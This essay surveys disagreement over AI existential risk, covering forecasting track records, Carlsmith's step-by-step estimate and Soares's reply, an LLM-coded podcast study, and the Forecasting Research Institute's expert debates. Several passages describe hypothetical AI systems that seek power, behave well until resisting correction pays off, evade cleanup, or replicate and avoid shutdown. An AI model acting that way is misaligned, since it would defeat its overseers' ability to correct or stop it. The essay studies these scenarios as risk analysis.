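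A larger group with similar views predicted benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one software engineering test (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

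These results are not directly comparable to the tournament's, because the forecasters looked one year ahead instead of three, and by late 2024 rapid progress on benchmarks was obvious to anyone following the field. The median forecast of 421 people is also more accurate than most of their individual forecasts. Within the group, those who expected AI to match humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so, as in the tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose broader view of AI was right.

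Other published records are harder to interpret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, but this is one person's reading. The yearly State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts. Without a probability for each forecast, the hit rate is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who picks only safe predictions will score higher than one who attempts difficult ones.

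### From three years to 2100

The evidence for forecasting skill covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but a forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers some 28,000 days.

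Forecasting skill may not transfer between subjects. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, notes that specialists often forecast poorly in their own fields and that superforecasters' skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question as an open problem. Even a perfect record on elections a year ahead would therefore leave doubt about a human's or an AI's forecasts for 2100.

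Benchmark forecasts also test only part of a risk estimate. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and extinction from AI a 0.38% chance, all of it by way of AGI. The chance of extinction if AGI arrives is then 0.38 / 0.80, or about 0.48%. If the sceptic became certain that AGI would arrive but kept that second figure, the overall estimate would rise only from 0.38% to 0.48%. Someone who also starts from 80% but puts extinction at 25% must believe that AGI, once it exists, has a 31% chance of killing everyone. They disagree almost entirely about what happens after AGI arrives, which MATH scores don't measure. The speed of progress does matter indirectly, because a faster arrival leaves less time to make systems safe. A forecaster who was badly surprised by AI progress should therefore also reconsider the chance of extinction if AGI arrives, though the forecasting error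 alone doesn't show how much to change it.

Humanity's survival is also weak evidence about whose estimate is better. Someone who gave extinction a 25% chance by 2100 gave survival 75%, while someone who said 0.38% gave survival 99.62%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower estimate will be 99.62 / 75, or about 1.33. If the 25% risk were spread evenly over the years, three years without extinction would give a ratio of only about 1.01, which is little reason for anyone to change their mind.

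The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by nine to one, while a no would favor the superforecasters by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one. Forecasts that give a high probability and an early date are easier to test. If humanity is still alive in late 2029, Marcus Williams's reported 70% chance of extinction within three years will look poor, by a ratio of more than three to one against a forecast that gave extinction almost no chance. But his estimate assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it will never be tested if governments act before then.

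## Which beliefs produce the different estimates?

Two people's estimates of the risk from AI can differ by a factor of twenty even if they disagree only a little about each part of the problem. A catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and multiplying their probabilities together compounds the small differences. Carlsmith (2021) gives a probability for each step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, so readers can see how this happens.

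### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems, which he calls APS systems, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by holding power over people.

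Each of his percentages assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The two right-hand columns show the estimates of hypothetical readers who differ from him by 15 points at every step, except that the last percentage can't rise by 15 points without exceeding 100%.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 50% | 80% |
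| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 99% |
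| Product | 5.1% | 0.8% | 18.2% |

The two readers' estimates differ by a factor of 22, though neither reader would find Carlsmith unreasonable on any one step. A fifteen-point change also matters more where the starting number is low. Raising a step from 40% to 55% multiplies the final estimate by 1.38, while raising one from 80% to 95% multiplies it by only 1.19. The steps that affect the estimate most are therefore the difficulty of making systems safe and the chance that a serious failure grows into a total one.

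Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He thinks planning will be useful for many tasks, but allows a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do the work without it. He puts the chance that safe systems will be hard to build at 40%. Developers pick systems by their measurable behaviour and don't directly control their objectives, but training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and tests should catch many problems before deployment. He expects less careful companies to deploy risky systems anyway. Even if those systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, that would be far short of humanity losing all power, and he thinks the world might still act at that point.

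He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. His own estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. His total was about 1% when he used low values for every step and about 40% when he used high ones.

### Soares's reply and the dispute over multiplying

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. Carlsmith's appendix gives a shorter, three-step version of the argument, and Soares assigned his own probabilities to each step in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

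| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity, catastrophically | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Timing contributes the least to this gap. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's 85% on timing, his total would rise to about 6%. If he adopted only the 95% on the last step, it would rise to about 22%. Still, Soares says that most of his remaining hope for survival is that AGI takes longer than he expects, and he would give much better odds if it came after 2070.

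Soares also suspected that his 77% was too low, because he had not corrected for what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. Carlsmith traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and discusses three ways multiplying many steps can mislead. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps pushes the total down. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 73% with three steps and 35% with ten, even if both versions describe the same events.

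People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the time Carlsmith's fifth step arises, safe systems have proved hard to build, companies have deployed unsafe ones anyway, and warnings have failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who instead imagines today's institutions responding to that damage will probably give the fifth step too low a probability. Finally, a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, and Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two to his estimate to account for this.

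He replies that using fewer steps is also risky, because a single broad question can hide how many separate things must go wrong. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method does not show that guessing the total directly works better. His three-step version also gave about 5%, though he admits this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

The fallacy can't be the main explanation for the gap between the two men, because both multiplied the same three steps. It also doesn't always favour sceptics. Suppose someone argues that humanity will survive only if five separate efforts all succeed, and gives each a 90% chance because they are reluctant to go higher. They get a 59% chance of survival and so a 41% risk, which is too high. The fallacy lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome a person breaks into steps, so that choice determines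 whether the estimate of risk is too low or too high.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, objects from the other direction. After accounting for the uncertainty in each step, he reaches a best estimate of about 1.6% and argues that "means are misleading" when that uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He says we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That can be true even if the overall risk isn't small. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% has a geometric mean of 1.4%, which fairly describes a middling world. But their probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 10%, nearly all of which comes from the 20% case.

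In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total. Raising the probabilities of the first five steps by no more than 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to bring the product to 10%.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Few experts publish their reasoning step by step. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to reconstruct it from interviews. They used language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which often run for two or three hours, released between April 2018 and March 2026. For each guest, the models extracted conclusions about AI's risks and the chain of premises leading to each one, then labelled each premise as a causal belief, a forecast, a claim about current or past facts, a value judgement or a definition.

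There were 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic chain with every pessimistic chain from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. They classified 82% of the pairs as having conclusions that no single person could hold together. Within those pairs, they looked for divergences, which are places where the two chains make incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence counts as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others, so one that merely follows from another disagreement is not a root. A pair can have several roots.

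The table below gives the average share of each type among the roots. The base rate is that type's share of all the premises in the same chains, which is the share one would expect among the roots if people disagreed equally often about everything they mentioned. The figures for definitions are the remainder after subtracting the other types.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of roots | Base rate |
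|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | Making AI more useful also makes it more controllable (LeCun) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past fact | Developers train AI on computers connected to the internet (Yudkowsky) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | Claims nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) | about 4% | about 5.5% |

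Causal beliefs are the most common roots of disagreement, but forecasts are more overrepresented. Guests rarely make forecasts, yet the share of forecasts among the roots is 2.4 times their share among the premises. Facts make up nearly two fifths of the arguments but cause only half as much disagreement as that share would suggest. Guests evidently cite many facts that their opponents would accept, but draw different conclusions from them.

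Values also make up a smaller share of the roots than their base rate. The method can detect a conflict of values. When the question was whether AI companions are good for human relationships, values made up about 30% of the roots, and one pair of guests disagreed only about values. The 2023 adversarial collaboration likewise traced the dispute over AI risk mainly to causal beliefs and forecasts.

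### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues illustrate the method with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared on separate episodes. LeCun concludes that people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat before anything smarter, and to add guardrails as they go. He also expects many companies to have powerful AI at the same time, so good systems can fight rogue ones. He thinks personal AI assistants will screen out manipulative messages as spam filters do now, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

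Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would have to be free of bugs, and people would have to keep it that way for a century or more. Nobody has ever done this with any complex software. Yampolskiy leaves that premise unstated, and the models added it. He also says that mathematical proofs about software are never completely certain, and that a system that rewrites itself could keep parts of its code elsewhere. Above all, people would have no second chance after an existential disaster.

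The models found seven divergences and classed three as roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (a forecast);
- whether good AI systems could make the failures of rogue ones recoverable (a causal belief);
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters from which nobody recovers (a fact).

The other four disagreements, including whether a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine is the better comparison, depend on the forecast about gradual improvement. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so none of the seven disagreements is about values.

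This analysis is useful, but it is tidier than the argument itself. Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance is his side of both the causal root and the factual root, so the analysis seems to count one disagreement twice. Calling the second root factual is also debatable. Yampolskiy can accept that countermeasures appeared in the past and deny only that they will work next time, which sounds more like a forecast. His premise that AI systems keep improving doesn't specify how fast, so it does not obviously contradict LeCun's claim that progress is gradual.

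The two conclusions may even be compatible. Nobody can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash, yet airlines manage the risk well enough. The comparison with AI fails only if a single AI failure would kill everyone. The crux therefore seems to be whether we could recover from a failure, because people who changed their minds about that would also change their conclusion.

### How far the podcast study can be trusted

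One host chose and questioned all of these guests, who were speaking to a general audience. The split between causal beliefs and forecasts might look different in technical papers, or among researchers who aren't invited onto podcasts.

The coding depends on language models at every stage. Two models did each task separately, and a third decided the result. Two doctoral students checked the 200 chains from 30 of the models' summaries of guests' remarks and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models reported the arguments in the summaries faithfully. The students did not check whether the models had sorted the divergences into the right types or identified the right roots, and the headline percentages depend on both.

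The study also covers only the reasons people state, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Guests left 42.5% of the value premises unspoken, and the models inferred them by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent. This is difficult, so the low share for values could partly reflect premises the models missed. Koçak and colleagues answer that the analysis included the inferred premises, and that the same procedure found plenty of conflict over values in the debate about companionship.

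The percentages count disagreements without measuring how much each one changes a person's estimate, so they don't show that causal beliefs explain 40% of the difference between a high p(doom) and a low one. For example, Carlsmith and Soares disagree at all three steps, so a count would attribute a third of the gap between their estimates to timing. On a logarithmic scale, which suits numbers that people multiply together, timing accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

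### Does an AI get its goals by design?

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal stories on each side and found that the main split was between design and emergence. On the design view, AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does. On the emergence view, training produces abilities and aims that nobody chose. Field found a similar split between people who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

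The best reason to trust design is that makers have a strong incentive to get it right. LeCun argues that social animals evolved a desire to dominate, but that people have no reason to build that desire into a machine and good reason to make the machine submissive. Engineers built jet engines without first having a general theory of safety. They refined the designs for decades, and the improvements also made the engines safer.

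The best reason on the other side is that developers do not specify an AI's goals the way engineers specify a turbine. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists among the standard grounds for concern that training may produce systems with goals although nobody set out to create them. Developers keep whatever scores well, but a system that shares their aims can earn the same score as one that merely behaves well under test, so they cannot tell from the score alone which they have built.

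LeCun's point about dominance does not refute the instrumental convergence argument, which assumes that an AI plans but not that it has an urge to dominate. The argument may still fail for other reasons. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that others have used to support it. The argument also applies only weakly to systems that do not plan, which is why Carlsmith makes planning a separate step.

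Some sceptics expect intelligence to bring good values. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. Carlsmith replies with the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess, which would get better at losing as it became smarter. It might understand why people prefer to win, or what they mean by "good", without wanting to act accordingly. The example shows that a system can be intelligent without having good values, but how often this would happen in systems trained on human data is still an empirical question.

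### Speed and second chances

Soares argued that the power of an AI could rise suddenly as its reasoning improves, because understanding 90% of what it takes to build a nanomachine does not give you a machine with 90% of the effect. People who expect gradual progress can point to the history of technology. Carlsmith replied to Soares that aeroplanes also either fly or don't, but the first ones, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the distance of about 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic.

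He found another of Soares's examples more convincing. Soares expects he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could never do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If a somewhat larger AI model thought better in that way, not just faster, its abilities could jump even though its developers had scaled it up smoothly. This is probably the best reason to expect abrupt change, because it doesn't require a break in the underlying trend.

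Experts who agreed about how fast AI will advance could still disagree about the risk. Carlsmith's report, for example, does not assume a sudden jump. He thinks failures could spread even if society sees them getting worse and has time to respond, because safety measures may be expensive or reduce performance, which gives an advantage to competitors who skip them.

Swoboda and colleagues examine three popular sceptical arguments, including "checkpoints for intervention", the argument that people will have chances to step in before a failure becomes a catastrophe. Its best support is that people have a long record of fixing failures. LeCun adds that defenders will have AI too, which makes a lone rogue system much less frightening.

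But that record contains only failures that someone survived to repair, so it would look the same whether or not an unrecoverable one were possible. Carlsmith also stresses that an AI, unlike earlier hazards such as nuclear contamination, could try to avoid being cleaned up, which would add to the difficulty. An AI with bad goals could behave well long after its release, until resisting correction became worth the risk. In that case, people would learn little about the dangerous failures from the early ones they catch and fix. LeCun's defence requires AI that is both trustworthy and powerful enough to win, so it also depends on whether developers can control what they build.

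Humanity could survive without the perfect software that Yampolskiy demands. If the chance of a fatal failure were 1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, its chance would be 90%. Developers who could keep lowering the annual risk would not need to guarantee that their software never fails. Still, one failure in a thousand years is a very high standard for a new technology, and developers can't reach it by learning from failures if those failures are unrecoverable.

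### Base rates or long arguments?

Some sceptics distrust the method of reasoning step by step towards a catastrophe. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, considers the risk important but is uneasy about estimates such as 80% by 2070. One of his reasons is that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts add uncertainty. Another is a selection effect. If more people look for reasons to worry than for reasons not to, and pass on what they find, a newcomer will meet more reasons to worry whatever the truth is.

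Carlsmith has similar doubts about his own report. He thinks visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He also talks about AI mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom are in the field because they are worried. He tried to allow for both problems in his numbers, and says it was difficult.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, goes further and says that arguments for existential risk have no testable content. Yudkowsky, by contrast, describes an AI finding security flaws, reaching the internet and improving itself unobserved. When Koçak and colleagues compared the two men, they found two roots of the disagreement, one of which was whether such a story can be tested. They concede that their five types do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as evidence. When the models could not fit a dispute of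 the second kind into a type, the researchers usually filed it under values, so some of the 11.1% for values may have little to do with what people think is good.

The strongest argument for starting from base rates is that people have feared many new technologies and none has wiped out humanity. The strongest counterargument is that none of those technologies could plan, so their record may not apply to AI. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the estimate depends on which past cases are counted. If an event happened in s of n cases, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) in the next case. For a hundred major technologies, none of which caused human extinction, that is 1/102, or about 1%. If the only case counted is the arrival of humans, whose much greater intelligence left chimpanzees at our mercy, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the arrival of much smarter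 AI would leave us at its mercy.

Neither figure is very reliable. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Counting that case would lower the estimate from 2/3 to 1/2. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved. To choose between the two comparisons, a forecaster must already have a view, which the formula doesn't provide, on whether advanced AI will behave more like a machine or more like a rival species.

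## Do the two sides move closer when they argue it out?

In two experiments, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had concerned forecasters argue with sceptical ones about AI risk for weeks or months. The two groups' estimates hardly converged in either experiment.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in the International Journal of Forecasting in 2025. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone. Next they worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage each team read another team's summary of its reasons and could revise its forecasts again.

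The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts on short-range questions and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. A correct forecast of human extinction cannot be rewarded after the event, so on the longest-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the tournament's estimates for AI. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups had an incentive to persuade, but neither moved the other much. They were much closer on short-range questions, such as when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the specialists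 expected in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

Readers of the results suspected the arguments never got a fair hearing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought many participants were new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction and had to learn it while considering many other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people underrated AI. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that team discussion dwindled over the months.

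### Eleven against eleven

FRI designed its next experiment partly to test these complaints. It was an eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI alone, held in April and May 2023, and a version of the report appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in December 2025. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptical participants, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The researchers expected each of them to give more than 10%.

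The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction counted, and so did a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

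| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

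Much of the movement had little to do with the debate. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said the policy response had encouraged them. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The sixth had shifted some probability towards an AI takeover that would not meet the study's definition of catastrophe, and so may have been no more optimistic than before. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one changed an estimate to correct a typing error.

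Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement: poor understanding, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations, and a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI.

### Did they understand each other?

The groups still disagreed after weeks of discussion, but misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason, because each could give the other's main arguments. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned group listed much the same points on the sceptics' behalf. For the concerned side, the sceptics could give the arguments that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, that progress has been fast, and that companies have incentives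 to be careless.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the first item, the argument that humanity's survival also requires many things to go right. The omission matters because this argument mirrors the sceptics' main one, and the overall estimate can change depending on which outcome one divides into steps.

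Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the misunderstanding theory "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. Moderate seems right. The researchers judged understanding by comparing the lists, without asking participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants complained that it hadn't. Still, participants could state most of the other side's case after weeks of discussion, so Alexander's explanation can't explain much of the disagreement in 2023, though it may hold for some participants in the tournament.

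### How to score a crux

The groups might instead have expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. They turned the best into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour.

Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. Each participant gave P(U), the probability of catastrophe, P(C), the probability that the crux comes true, and P(U|C), the probability of catastrophe if it does. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the crux fails, P(U|not C), because the other three numbers determine it:

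P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, thinks a crux is 25% likely to come true, and would raise that estimate to 35% if it did. That case contributes 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 of the 20 percentage points. The other 11.25 must come from the 75% chance that the crux fails, so the estimate in that case must be 11.25 / 0.75 = 15%. Anyone who would become more worried if a crux came true must therefore become less worried if it failed. An answer of 90% instead of 35% would be impossible, because the first case alone would contribute 22.5 points, more than the full 20. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 answers, about 2% of the total, as incoherent.

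The value of information (VOI) measures how far a person can expect the answer to move them. It averages the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero when the new estimate q equals the old estimate p, and it grows as q moves away from p. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. With base-10 logarithms, the VOI in the example is about 0.0093. The maximum for the same person is 0.217, the VOI of a question that would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, so this crux has 4.3% of the maximum VOI.

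The value of discrimination (VOD) compares two people. If they estimate the risk at a and b, their disagreement is J = D(a, b) + D(b, a), and the VOD is how much of it they can expect the answer to remove:

VOD = J(now) − [w × J(if C) + (1 − w) × J(if not C)]

The researchers calculated the weight w, a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, from the geometric mean of their odds. The two people can expect to end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative. These formulas reproduce the percentages in the report, apart from rounding.

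The table gives median answers for some of the questions. The medians in a row often come from different people, so they need not satisfy the equation for P(U).

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptical | Concerned estimate of catastrophe, if yes / if no | Sceptical estimate of catastrophe, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
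| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers declare a war that lasts at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
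| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Learning how AI affects economic growth, which people often argue about, would not change the median estimate in either group. Neither would learning whether the US government will require testing before companies deploy AI. For each group, the most informative question was whether people they already trust would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

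### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

With eleven people on each side, there were 121 pairs of opponents. For 49 of them, the question most likely to reduce disagreement was whether evaluators would find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through that pair's numbers, using the aliases Blake for the sceptic and Yael for the concerned participant:

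| | Estimate now | Chance of the finding | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in points | 22.7 | | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If the answer is yes, the two move further apart, because Yael would react far more strongly than Blake. They move closer if it is no, which both think is more likely. Giving yes the compromise weight of 22.2%, the average gap afterwards is about 21.7 points, one point less than today's 22.7. The report gives the reduction as 1.22 points, apparently by taking 5.35% of today's gap, although that percentage was measured on the logarithmic scale.

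The reduction is small for the same reason that the person at 20% had to fall to 15%. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is Yael's current estimate. The gap is likely to narrow only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. The compromise weight is about nine percentage points below Yael's own figure, and Yael's two possible estimates are 11 points apart, so using the compromise weight shifts their average by only 9% of 11 points, or about one point.

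Resolving a crux can settle a large disagreement if two people differ strongly about whether it will happen but agree about what it would imply for the risk. In an invented example from the report, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so finding out whether the growth happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

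The real participants disagreed about both parts. The researchers asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The median answer was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Of the 22 participants, 10 said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect, and opinion was divided within both groups. Some took the growth as evidence that people can control very powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI powerful enough to be dangerous had arrived. Such growth would therefore be more likely to widen the disagreement between the two groups than to narrow it.

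The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1%. Seven years of evidence may also be a poor guide to a period that runs to 2100. Each question in the study covered a single event, so the answers don't show how people would respond to several alarming findings at once. For now, the results are evidence against the idea that the two groups mainly disagree about the next few years.

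### A thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future than about this century. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below four out of ten.

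| Chance that AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Over the whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are separate medians, so the periods do not add up to the totals. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics said never.

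The sceptics gave three reasons why AI could surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but take another 350 years to displace them. They expected a long tail of important tasks that still need a person, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that people might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20.4% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

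The similar totals of 40% and 30% exaggerate the agreement, because they combine extinction with much milder outcomes. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, of a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI. Also, no one has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. But the answers show that the sceptics did not think advanced AI impossible or harmless. One wrote that a 1% risk is high, and another that risks of 1% and 25% should lead to the same policy.

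### What counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement was not really about AI. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the groups disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics applied the word to the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and doubted that past cases are much of a guide to AI.

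Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed this diagnosis. One objected that the groups differ in general worldview only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, that may be special pleading. Another suggested that history favours the sceptics, who can point out that nothing like this has happened. Anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will occur, whatever their temperament. The experiment cannot show which reading is right, because it covered only AI. The institute proposed repeating it on another subject.

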